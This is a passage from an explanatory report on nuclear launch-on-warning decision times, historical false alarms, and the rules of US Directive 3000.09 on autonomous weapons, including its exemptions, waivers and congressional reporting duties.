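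The main alternative to launch on warning is to ride out the attack and then retaliate with whatever survives. American documents usually call launch on warning "launch under attack". By contrast, Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains that in a Soviet "launch from under attack", leaders would wait for nuclear explosions on their own territory, then fire while more warheads were still arriving. They would lose some missiles by waiting, but would have much better evidence than a radar track.

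A country can also keep the ability to launch on warning without planning to use it. Ford (2010), in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, thinks critics and officials often talk past each other on this point. Critics point out that the United States and Russia keep missiles ready to leave within minutes, and officials answer that neither country has committed itself to firing them on a warning. Both statements can be true, so the missiles' readiness does not show how much choice a president would have.

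### From the first signal to the launch

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), a report by US senators Hart and Goldwater, puts the flight time of a Soviet intercontinental missile at about 30 minutes. *'A House of Dynamite'* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2025) gives just under 30 minutes from Russia to the American East Coast and about 33 from North Korea. Most of the public figures for the steps between launch and impact come from Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, whose *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* describes the procedure as it stood in early 2018. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) gives an older figure for the president's decision time, as understood by Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser.

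| Step | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Flight of an intercontinental missile | About 30 minutes | Hart and Goldwater; Blair |
| Flight of a missile from a submarine stationed well forward | About 15 minutes | Blair |
| First assessment by the warning crews | Within 3 minutes of the first sensor data | Blair |
| Briefing for the president | As little as 30 seconds | Blair |
| President's decision | 6 minutes or less in some cases | Blair |
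| President's decision, as Brzezinski understood it | 3 to 7 minutes | National Security Archive |
| Preparing and sending the order | About 2 minutes | Blair |
| Launch from silos, counted from the president's order | Under 5 minutes | Blair |
| Launch from submarines, counted from the president's order | About 15 minutes | Blair |

The president, like the destroyer's captain, has only the time left after the other steps. If the satellites take one minute to detect the launch, the crews three minutes to assess it and the silos five minutes to fire, a 30-minute flight leaves 21 minutes to find the president, brief him and let him decide. A 15-minute flight leaves six minutes.

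The tighter deadline therefore comes from submarines. Hart and Goldwater worried that their missiles would destroy radars and command posts early in an attack. If they were right, the six-minute deadline is mainly set by how long the president could still give an order, and the silos might not be hit until later.

### A president with six minutes

Blair thinks a president in this position has very little to decide. The president's main options fit on one page, prepared long in advance. He may ask for something else, but an improvised plan would take hours or days to carry out, while a prepared one takes minutes. His senior advisers should be on the call, but Blair reports that they often weren't notified in time, both in exercises and in real alerts over foreign missile launches. Sometimes none of them joined, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command.

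Everyone below the president works from a checklist and expects him to approve retaliation. General Lee Butler, a former commander of the strategic forces, said that planners had "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch" before the first warhead arrived. Blair calls this "jamming" the president. He says it remained normal in exercises even after Barack Obama told the Pentagon to rely less on launch on warning. If Blair is right, the sensor report largely determines the president's decision, even though the president has sole authority to make it.

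Blair campaigned for the abolition of nuclear weapons, and outsiders cannot check his account of the exercises. But James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who wants to keep the silo missiles, also thinks the time pressure is dangerous. He once commanded NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that assesses missile warnings. Winnefeld (2019) says in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* that after watching many exercises he expects a president to be uncertain during those minutes. An uncertain president might launch on a false alarm, as Blair fears, or fail to respond to a real attack. In the second case, the sensors would not have decided the matter.

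### What a president loses by waiting

Blair himself provides much of the evidence against his argument. American submarines at sea can wait months for an order, and he estimates that the two normally ready to fire in the Pacific could launch about 200 warheads. A president who waits may lose the 400 missiles in silos and perhaps his own life, but the country can still retaliate. The main disagreement is over whether the president would know and believe this while a general was asking for his decision.

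Winnefeld proposes to make waiting an official option, which he calls "decide under attack". The president would order retaliation by submarines, bombers and any surviving silo missiles, but the order would take effect only after a few hours. If the alarm proved false, he would cancel it. If the attack was real and killed him, the forces would carry out the order. A false alarm could lead to a launch only if, after giving the order, the president died or lost the whole command system in peacetime and no successor could cancel it, which Winnefeld considers extremely unlikely. But the plan requires the president to trust that the forces would receive and obey his order after his death, so it depends on solving the "always" problem first.

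Waiting also allows time to check the infrared satellites' warning against radar. Hart and Goldwater regarded this check as a fundamental part of the warning system's design, but the radars detect intercontinental missiles several minutes after the satellites do.

### How far to believe an alarm

An alarm's credibility depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded. Let *a* be the chance of an attack in some period, *d* the share of attacks the system detects, and *f* the number of serious false alarms expected in the same period. The probability that an alarm is real is then roughly *ad*/(*ad* + *f*).

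Suppose, only for illustration, that the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 each year, and that the warning system detects 99% of attacks and produces one serious false alarm every two years. Over 1,000 years it would give about one real alarm and 500 false ones, so any one alarm would have about a 0.2% chance of being real. In a week of severe crisis, when the chance of an attack is 5%, the same system would have a 4.95% chance of giving a real alarm and would give about 0.0096 false alarms on average, so an alarm would be about 84% likely to be real.

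In peacetime, an officer who dismisses an alarm because nobody starts a nuclear war out of the blue will be right about 998 times in 1,000. In the crisis he can no longer rely on that argument. But about one alarm in six is still false, and he has to recognise those false alarms without the reasoning that served him best in peacetime. His forces will probably also be on higher alert, so a mistake could escalate further.

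The false-alarm rate in the example is a guess, but the American record gives a rough idea of it. Hart and Goldwater list four alarms during 1979 and the first half of 1980 that were serious enough to bring senior officers into a "threat assessment conference". At that rate, the chance that an alarm during a crisis is real drops from 84% to 49%. If better software cut false alarms to one every ten years, that chance would rise to 96%. So an improved system produces fewer false alarms, but people have better reason to believe those that remain. Podvig thinks the poor reliability of Soviet warning equipment helped its operators, because they knew not to trust it.

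A second sensor can give the president reason to doubt a warning even during a crisis, when a general suspicion of attacks out of the blue cannot. Suppose it detects 99% of real attacks, wrongly confirms 1% of false alarms, and fails independently of the first. If it shows nothing, the probability of a real attack in the crisis week falls from 84% to about 5%. This is good support for the skeptics, provided the second sensor is independent and its result reaches the president in time.

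An 84% probability does not necessarily justify a launch. Under the captain's rule, the threshold for firing depends on how bad each mistake would be. If a mistaken launch would be ten times as bad as losing the silo missiles, the president should be 91% sure before he fires, so he should wait. A ruler who expects to lose his whole arsenal might think the two mistakes equally bad, in which case his threshold would be 50% and he would launch on the same alarm.

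### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a huge Soviet missile attack. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, satellite data had not confirmed any missiles after six minutes, and leaders decided not to retaliate.

Software that simulated an attack was testing NORAD's computers when its data somehow entered the live display. The press wrongly blamed a training tape loaded by mistake. The following year, NORAD's commander wrote in a letter, since published by the National Security Archive, that investigators could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

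Brzezinski said that his military assistant woke him at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. He was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and was a minute from telephoning Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places this in November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980, and there is some doubt that it happened as Brzezinski told it. If it did, a very experienced adviser believed the attack was real until data from separate sensors changed his mind.

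At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The alarm was caused by a 46-cent chip that had failed in equipment that sent messages from NORAD to the other command posts. These messages normally carried zeros for the number of attacking missiles, and the chip was replacing some of them with twos.

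Hart and Goldwater found that officers at all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were false, for three reasons: the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a plausible attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. On 6 June the error came back, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

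The two senators thought the United States had come nowhere near nuclear war, because people had recognised the error and prevented anything irrevocable. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, was more worried. It testified in 1985 that American forces "came uncomfortably close to premature reactions". They were partly judging different things. Starting a bomber's engines is far less serious than launching a missile, but an opponent might notice it and respond. In 1980 reporters asked whether Soviet officers could have seen the American alert and put their own forces on alert. A defence official would not rule it out, and said he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

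On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system that had entered service less than a year earlier indicated one American missile, then several. Stanislav Petrov's crew checked the equipment and found no malfunction, but the visual picture from the satellite showed no launch. Petrov thought the attack was too small to be real and a surprise attack was unlikely, and he knew the system was new and prone to errors. He reported the alarm as false. Investigators later found that the system's software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

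In the fourth case, on 25 January 1995, the equipment seems to have worked. A Russian radar detected a research rocket launched from Norway, much larger than earlier rockets from the same site. Norway had given notice of the launch, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators. Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase to speak with his commanders. Podvig doubts this because no disinterested source with knowledge of the events has confirmed it, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin a day later. He names no officer who doubted the alarm or explained why, so the case is weak evidence about human judgment.

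### Judgment, procedure and luck

The London think tank Chatham House studied 13 such incidents and credited individuals, who often disobeyed protocol, with having "saved the day", as reported by the Taipei Times (2014). Podvig thinks this exaggerates Petrov's part. The first alarm went up the chain automatically, and higher command posts would probably have recognised it as false without him. Even if they had believed it, their most serious step would have been a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for a launch order but did not order a launch. In peacetime, Soviet missiles could not physically carry out a launch order until the leadership had sent this command. The General Staff would then have waited for nuclear explosions.

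Soviet planners could accept that delay because they expected enough weapons to survive. Podvig cites a document in which only about 15% of mobile launchers were assumed to survive an attack, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. If this is right, the procedure did not require Petrov or anyone else to judge an alarm correctly within a few minutes, and the Soviet case shows that alarms are much easier to judge well when a country does not plan to launch on warning.

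The American officers of 1980 had weaker procedural safeguards. The duty officer at Strategic Air Command had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of an attack. The instructions were later changed to require him, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with the data coming directly from the sensors. NORAD had no display of what it was sending to other command posts. Officers made the comparison anyway and reached the right answer, which does show human judgment working.

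They also had some luck with the date. On 15 March 1980, eleven weeks before the chip failed, the Soviet Union fired four missiles from submarines in a training exercise, and the apparent path of one was odd enough to cause a threat conference. If the chip had failed that day, the sensors would have shown real missiles alongside the false ones. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued more generally that these alarms could have gone worse if they had coincided with Soviet tests or a political crisis.

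Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, told the president to expect more false alerts but promised that "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible action. The four cases don't justify that much confidence. Sagan calls the difficulty of interpreting them "the catch 22 of close calls". Even if each alarm had carried a one in five chance of ending in a nuclear launch, there would still have been a 41% chance that all four ended safely. They are also a selected sample, because few people would be left to study an alarm that had started a nuclear war.

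The famous alarms are also unrepresentative because routine successes attract no attention. Between January 1979 and June 1980, American officers held 147 conferences about detections of possible threats to North America. Four alarms led to a conference at the next level, and none led to the one that would have included the president. Past near misses show only that failure is possible, although NTI (2025), an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, argues that they "demonstrate that failure is likely".

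The American process has also changed since then. Blair says that officials never notified a president of an alarm during the Cold War, but that they notified presidents of ambiguous threats multiple times in the decade or so before 2018. More countries were testing missiles, and Strategic Command had begun starting the process earlier to gain time, sometimes before a missile had left the ground. Earlier notice gives a president longer to think, but it also means he hears about more alarms that warning crews would once have dismissed without him.

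### American, Russian and Chinese postures

The United States still keeps its silo missiles ready to launch within minutes, and its latest reviews have focused on options for using nuclear weapons rather than on that readiness. In March 2026, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators that he did not plan a formal nuclear posture review because the 2018 review was good enough (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review*). In August he described a new review of the guidance for using nuclear weapons (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say*, 2026). Liang (2026), in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*, says the review will recommend more options for limited nuclear war. A wider choice of weapons and targets would not give a president more time to decide, and the same short briefing would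 have to cover the extra choices.

Russian doctrine now mentions launch on warning openly. The 2020 version reserved the right to use nuclear weapons on "reliable data" about a launch of ballistic missiles against Russia or its allies. In 2024 the government extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Specialists disagree about how closely practice matches the text, and outsiders can't settle the question because they can't see the actual procedure. *Strategic Command and Control*, an undated page by the Federation of American Scientists, says the Soviet system was built around launch on warning and that Russia kept this posture. Podvig disagrees, saying that Soviet planners considered it but chose to ride out an attack, partly because their radars could not give enough warning. He thinks the basic procedure is probably unchanged and that the new wording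 may be meant to keep an attacker guessing.

China is moving most clearly toward launch on warning, though most of the evidence comes from the United States, its rival. According to the Pentagon's December 2025 report, summarised by Erickson (2025), Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within about 90 seconds of launch, and an alert can reach a command centre in three to four minutes. The report also says China has probably loaded more than 100 missiles into silos. In December 2024 the Chinese military fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession, which the Pentagon took as a sign that it could launch rapidly from silos (The Washington Times, 2025). Gebara (2026), in testimony to the House of Representatives, described a "policy shift" toward launch on warning, or what the Chinese call an early-warning counterstrike. The silo tests and faster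 satellites are stronger evidence of China's growing ability to launch on warning than of a decision by its leaders to do so whenever an alarm sounds.

The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* considers it unlikely that China will automate retaliation, which fits the skeptics' view. But it also finds that Chinese experts want to fuse data from different kinds of sensors, and are optimistic that AI can tell real alarms from false ones. Fusing the data could weaken the check of comparing two independent sources. In June 1980, officers at Strategic Air Command caught the error because they could compare NORAD's numbers with the sensor data. An officer who received only one combined assessment could not make such a comparison, even under a pledge that humans will order every launch.

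## What does DoD Directive 3000.09 require?

Pledges that humans will order every launch concern nuclear weapons. Directive 3000.09, an internal Pentagon policy from November 2012, is the main written rule for the destroyer's guns and for most other American weapons that can pick their own targets. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. It was the first major update, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

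DoD Directive 3000.09 sets conditions for lethal autonomous weapons and requires senior officials to approve some of these weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that American policy prohibits neither their development nor their use. News reports have often mistakenly treated the directive as a ban on weapons that attack without a human's approval.

### Why "judgment" and not "control"

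The directive's central requirement is that designers build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets an operator has selected. The requirement applies to the design, so a weapon that makes such judgment possible can meet it even if people don't exercise that judgment well. A separate provision requires the people who authorise or operate the weapon to take appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

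The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. It explains how to get approval for weapons that choose their own targets, which would be pointless if a person had to decide on every attack. According to the Congressional Research Service, the human judgment it requires means involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A commander who sends a drone to search a valley for an hour and attack targets it selects can therefore comply without ever seeing what it hits.

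Controlling a weapon is different from judging whether to use it. An officer who presses a key for each of forty strikes in ten minutes controls the weapon but hardly judges anything. A commander who spends a day studying a valley, finds that nobody lives there and then releases a drone has used a good deal of judgment, even if he can't call the drone back. The American wording allows this, with some justification, since a key press can be a formality. But the commander's judgment can go out of date. If the governments agree a ceasefire twenty minutes after he releases the drone, it will still carry out an attack he would no longer order.

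"Appropriate" is deliberately vague. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls it "a flexible term" because the right level of human judgment varies between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. Just Security notes that American diplomats told the United Nations much the same in 2016. This flexibility is reasonable in a policy that covers everything from homing missiles to drone swarms, but it also means the text sets no minimum level of human judgment below which officials must refuse a weapon.

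### Which weapons need senior approval

An autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, unless the service intends to use it in one of these exempt ways:

- as a semi-autonomous weapon, with no mode in which it is intended to work autonomously
- under an operator's supervision, to intercept sudden or massed attacks on a crewed platform or a base with people in it, firing only at materiel, meaning equipment
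- under an operator's supervision, to defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against materiel
- to apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, for example by jamming a radar

Three officials must approve at each review. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second. A working group of lawyers, testers, AI specialists and military staff supports the reviewers.

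| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows it | The finished weapon, its training and its doctrine have been shown to allow it |
| Time and area | Attacks stay within the commander's intended limits, or the weapon breaks off or consults an operator | No separate check |
| Non-targets | The design and planned use account for the risk to them | No separate check |
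| Failure and tampering | The design reduces the chance and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed performance in such conditions, and engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Training and controls | No separate check | Operators have adequate training and clear ways to switch functions on and off |
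| AI principles | Plans exist to follow them | Use of the weapon will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

This list is demanding, although some of its words are weaker than they look. The directive calls for minimising failures, but its glossary defines this as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. However, the glossary counts decoys, jamming, operator error and unforeseen battlefield situations as causes of failure, so the reviewers can't dismiss a weapon's vulnerability to deception on the grounds that its software worked as written.

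The first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), said that testing and training would "ensure" that weapons worked as anticipated. The 2023 version says only that they would provide "sufficient confidence" of this, which is probably more honest. The 2023 version also added the limits on area, the check on risks to non-targets and the duty to monitor for changes.

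An exempt weapon still needs testing, training, a legal review, the ordinary approvals for buying weapons, and documentation of why the exemption applies. The services seem to decide for themselves whether a weapon is exempt, because the working group advises on this only when they ask.

### A supervised gun

If the destroyer's gun can fire by itself at incoming missiles and aircraft while a sailor watches, ready to press a stop key, it is an autonomous weapon in that mode. The Navy can still field it without the senior review, because it defends a crewed ship against sudden attacks under a sailor's supervision. An incoming aircraft would probably count as materiel even with a pilot inside.

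The sailor's supervision of the gun is doubtful. Under the Department of Defense's definition, he must be able to stop an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Bode and Watts report a time of six seconds for several such defences. If the sailor needs two seconds to notice that the gun has chosen a target and two more to press the key, he has two left to work out whether the choice is wrong. One could argue that he isn't really supervising the gun, and that it needs the senior review after all. But the exemption exists for attacks that arrive too fast for people to handle one by one, so the Navy needs it most when supervision is least meaningful.

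The exemption for crewed ships covers only interception. If engineers connected the gun's software to missiles that automatically hit the launcher ashore, the senior officials would have to review the combination. The directive therefore requires review roughly where self-defence becomes escalation, and skeptics can fairly cite this limit as evidence for their view.

The limit is less clear for uncrewed vessels. The 2012 exemptions covered weapons that defended crewed bases or were fired from the crewed platforms they protected. The 2023 text added networked defence, in which the weapon is fired from somewhere else, and the exemption for uncrewed vehicles and vessels. This second exemption covers "defending" them and doesn't limit defence to intercepting an attack. If the destroyer were an uncrewed boat with a remote supervisor, the wording would arguably let the Navy field, without senior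 review, a weapon that hit the launcher ashore, though the drafters may not have intended this.

### A drone that hunts out of contact

A drone that hunts mobile missile launchers, by contrast, would have to go through the whole procedure. Suppose a commander gives it one hour to search a stretch of coast where jamming cuts off its radio. He has told it what type of vehicle to attack, but a type of vehicle does not count as a "specific target group" in the directive's glossary, which means something like one particular formation of tanks. The drone is therefore autonomous. No exemption applies, because nobody can supervise the drone, it is not defending anything and it uses lethal force.

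At the first review, the drone's developers must show that its attacks will stay within the intended time and area. A weapon that can't stay within those limits must end the attack or get an operator's input. This drone has no radio, so it must end the attack.

They must also account for the risk to other vehicles. Suppose the drone mistakes one ordinary truck in a thousand for a launcher. On average, it will make 0.02 such mistakes if it inspects 20 trucks on a desert road, and two if it inspects 2,000 around a port. The commander's choice of area changes the risk a hundredfold, so the reviewers have to examine how he will choose it and how the software recognises a launcher. Approval for the desert may not cover the port, because a substantially different environment, target set, algorithm or enemy countermeasure can require another two reviews.

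If the drone passes, it can enter service with no human to approve its attacks or to monitor and stop them. The commander exercises the required human judgment by deciding to send it.

The developers might avoid the senior review by keeping the radio and having an operator choose each target. The drone could still contain software for finding and attacking targets on its own, much like Anduril's Altius, because the exemption depends on how the service intends to use it. Under the directive, a regional commander needs specific approval to switch such a weapon to autonomous use, but once he has the weapon, only that rule prevents him from doing so.

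The 2012 directive exempted semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from senior review only if they could not choose their own targets after losing contact. The 2023 text drops that condition. The change probably matters less than it seems, because a drone intended to choose targets after losing contact has an autonomous mode and therefore still needs senior review.

### What a waiver removes

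The deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", a term the directive does not define. The 2012 text lists the officials who may request a waiver as the under secretary for policy, the under secretary then in charge of acquisition and technology, "and" the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The 2023 text lists four officials joined by "or", so any one of them may request it.

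The waiver covers senior approval and the checks that go with it. The general duties to test the weapon and design it for appropriate human judgment are elsewhere in the directive, so on a plain reading they still apply under a waiver. But three senior officials would no longer confirm that anyone had met those duties. The 2012 text expressly barred the deputy secretary from waiving the legal review. The 2023 text omits that limit, but a waiver probably would not remove legal reviews, because another paragraph and separate Pentagon directives still require them.

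The directive doesn't limit how long a waiver lasts. The department could field the hunting drone in the first week of a war and keep using it for years without a senior review, unless the deputy secretary set an end date or someone in Congress objected.

### What lies outside the directive

The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided or manually guided munitions, or systems that are not weapons. Other rules may cover them.

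These are serious gaps for escalation. Suppose an American program detects an intrusion into the destroyer's network and automatically disables the coastal state's radars in response. The coastal state might take the sudden loss as the start of an air attack and fire everything it has. The destroyer would have fired no missile, and nobody would have had to bring the program before the senior officials. An unarmed surveillance drone that strays over a naval base could cause a similar reaction.

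The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it apparently does not cover the planning software on the regional commander's staff, which forecasts a salvo and ranks a strike on the base. It would cover the same target-ranking function if that function were part of a missile system. Yet the planning software might do more to widen the war than any gun on the ship.

*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, would close this gap by treating the software that merges sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. The idea is attractive because that software influences which attacks take place. But a broad definition could require three senior officials to review software for weather forecasting and fuel planning, so the drafters would need to limit it. One sensible limit would be to cover only software that recommends a particular target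 or strike.

For AI outside weapons, the Pentagon has six general tenets of responsible AI, set out in a 2021 memo, that call for oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. In October 2026 the GAO published a survey of officials on ten AI projects, including tools that identify targets and support tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on four of the projects said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the project after deployment. The survey covered a small sample of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Still, the GAO official who led the review pointed out that the tenets are in a memo, which has less force than a department instruction. The office that teaches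 people about the tenets had filled three of its ten posts.

According to NDTV, the Pentagon's April 2026 targeting doctrine says that relying on AI alone raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and requires unambiguous ethical guidelines, but the doctrine doesn't supply them.

Even for weapons that the directive covers, none of the checks concerns escalation. The glossary defines an unintended engagement as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable harm to bystanders. If the destroyer's gun shoots down a military aircraft that the captain wanted shot down, the gun has worked properly, even if the shot starts a war. A flash war could in principle consist entirely of intended engagements. Reviewing one weapon at a time cannot address that danger, so the military has to rely on rules of engagement and the judgment of senior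 commanders.

### Too vague, or vague where it should be?

A Pentagon spokesperson said the directive was designed to ensure that the department could develop and field autonomous weapons safely and lawfully if it needed them, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). On this reading, the department requires demanding reviews and has deliberately not banned the weapons, because nobody can say in advance which ones will be acceptable.

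Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty against killer robots, finds the standard too vague. The standard sets no minimum level of judgment, which supports that criticism. Even an outsider who knew everything about the hunting drone could not show that an hour was too long or the search area too large. The officials' best reply is that a fixed rule would get some cases wrong, for example by allowing a drone twenty minutes over a crowded port but not two hours over an empty sea. This is a good argument for flexible limits, but a weaker one for giving the public no examples of weapons that failed the test.

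Just Security recommends clearer definitions instead of a new policy. Its best example is a drone swarm sent to attack a particular tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then search for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that a human selected. If they are, the swarm is semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review. Otherwise, it may need that review. The answer could also determine whether the commander who approved the original attack is responsible for a mistaken one.

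Just Security also discusses "agentic warfare", Scale AI's term for systems that plan, test and carry out several steps of an operation. Such a system might propose a target, choose a drone and revise the plan after the first strike. Each drone could pass its review without anyone reviewing the agent that connects them.

American allies use different words for a similar idea. Britain's 2022 policy on defence AI opposes systems that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their life. Australia, in a 2019 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, described a "system of control" that builds up through design, testing, training, legal review and orders for use. The British policy rules out a type of system, which the American directive doesn't, though "context-appropriate" is about as open to argument as the directive's "appropriate". Control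 in the Australian paper doesn't require a person to approve each shot. The three governments may be closer in practice than their wording suggests.

### Reviews and waivers behind closed doors

No public count seems to exist of how many weapons have gone through the senior review or received waivers. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop in 2023 that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed or is developing lethal autonomous weapons. Just Security reads the directive as suggesting that the United States does not currently authorise offensive, fully autonomous weapons, and knows of no reports to the contrary. That cannot be confirmed from the text alone, because the directive would allow such a weapon as soon as the right officials approved it.

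Congress should know more than the public. The annual defence acts for fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026 require the secretary of defense to send its defence committees:

- notice of any change to the directive within 30 days, with the reasons
- a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons
- notice of any waiver within 30 days

The newest requirement is the duty to report waivers to Congress. AGORA's online copy of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* shows that each notice must explain the waiver, describe the weapon and say how long the waiver is expected to last. The duty also applies to any successor to the directive, so the Pentagon can't avoid it by replacing the directive. The notice must be unclassified but may have a classified annex, and the law doesn't require the secretary to publish any of it.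 The thirty-day deadline runs from the date of the waiver, so Congress might learn of an urgently fielded weapon after its first battles.

Reporting also depends on the administration's cooperation. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* says the administration has refused to follow some directions in recent defence legislation or denied that Congress may limit its power. This complaint is general and doesn't show that anyone has withheld a waiver notice.

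### The overdue update

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the defense secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also for rigorous testing. The order also requires the updated directive to promote AI systems that respect the chain of command, and defines that chain as a succession of "individuals". A machine could hardly hold a place in it, so the definition supports the skeptics' weak claim about formal authority.

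The directive also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that someone can monitor them and take corrective action "as needed". Under a strict reading, the drone that hunts for an hour out of contact would be hard to reconcile with this requirement, since nobody can correct it during that time. Officials could answer that no correction is needed in that hour if the commander has chosen the area well. A government that wanted to field such weapons quickly would presumably prefer this looser reading.

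A week after the order, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected to the deadline in a letter to the defense secretary. Gallego (2026) warned that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that if the United States could lose its bases in an allied country over such an incident, an enemy would have a reason to cause one by deceiving a hastily fielded weapon.

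The deadline passed on 3 September, and by early December there was no public sign of a new directive. The 2023 text appears to remain in force, though the Pentagon could have written a new one and notified the committees but not yet the public.

The Pentagon has speeded up some related reviews. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an order of 28 September on weapons that shoot down drones. Under the order, lawyers should finish a review within ten days of receiving the information they need, and a service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Many supervised counter-drone weapons probably fall under the directive's exemptions for local defence, so these ordinary legal and safety reviews may be the main scrutiny they get.

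Congress has made the directive's reporting duties law, but not the directive itself. In 2026 some senators tried to go further. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona added a provision to the annual defense bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. A Senate panel also approved rules on the subject, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). But Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's bill in July in protest at the war with Iran, and negotiators were still working on a final version in November, as Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports. Unless Congress passes something stronger, a defense secretary can rewrite the directive on his own authority, as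 long as he tells the congressional committees within 30 days.

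## How reliable must a machine be before it is trusted?

Directive 3000.09 calls for testing that gives "sufficient confidence" in an autonomous weapon, but it doesn't specify how often the weapon may fail. American rules give numbers for one kind of failure, the accidental detonation of a nuclear weapon. Skeptics of flash war can fairly cite these rules as evidence that armed forces take seriously the demand that some accidents never happen. A similar standard would be very hard to meet for software that interprets a radar picture, because engineers cannot argue for its safety in the same way.

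### One in a billion

In January 1968 an American bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule, in Greenland, without causing a nuclear explosion. That March Carl Walske, a senior Pentagon official for atomic energy, set new limits on the risk of an accidental one. Under the Walske criteria, a weapon's chance of detonating by accident in normal storage and handling must be no more than one in a billion over its lifetime. In abnormal conditions, such as a burning aircraft or a sinking submarine, the limit is one in a million. Earlier limits had ranged from one in a million to one in 20,000. If 5,000 weapons all met the one-in-a-billion limit, the chance of any accidental detonation in normal conditions over their lifetimes would be at most 1 in 200,000.

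Nobody can test a billion weapons, so engineers use the physical design to argue that a weapon is safe. A barrier keeps stray electricity away from the parts that set off the explosive. Electricity can get through only by way of a "strong link", a switch that responds to one particular pattern of signals. Engineers choose a pattern that lightning or a damaged cable would almost never produce. The weapon also contains "weak links", parts that it needs to detonate and that a fire would ruin before the barrier gave way.

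According to Live Science's *What stops nuclear weapons from accidentally detonating?*, the US Department of Energy requires several nested, largely independent sets of these parts. Two sets reduce the risk to one in a million, and three reduce it to one in a billion. As with Lowther and McGiffin's three algorithms, each set can fail about once in 1,000 accidents and still meet these figures, if the failures are independent. Engineers can heat the parts to see which fails first, but it is harder to check that the failures are independent.

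The Walske criteria also cover only accidental explosions. If a president launched missiles on a false alarm, every warhead could explode as designed and still meet the criteria. They show that the United States will go to great trouble to prevent such accidents, but they set no standard for the software that warns or advises the president.

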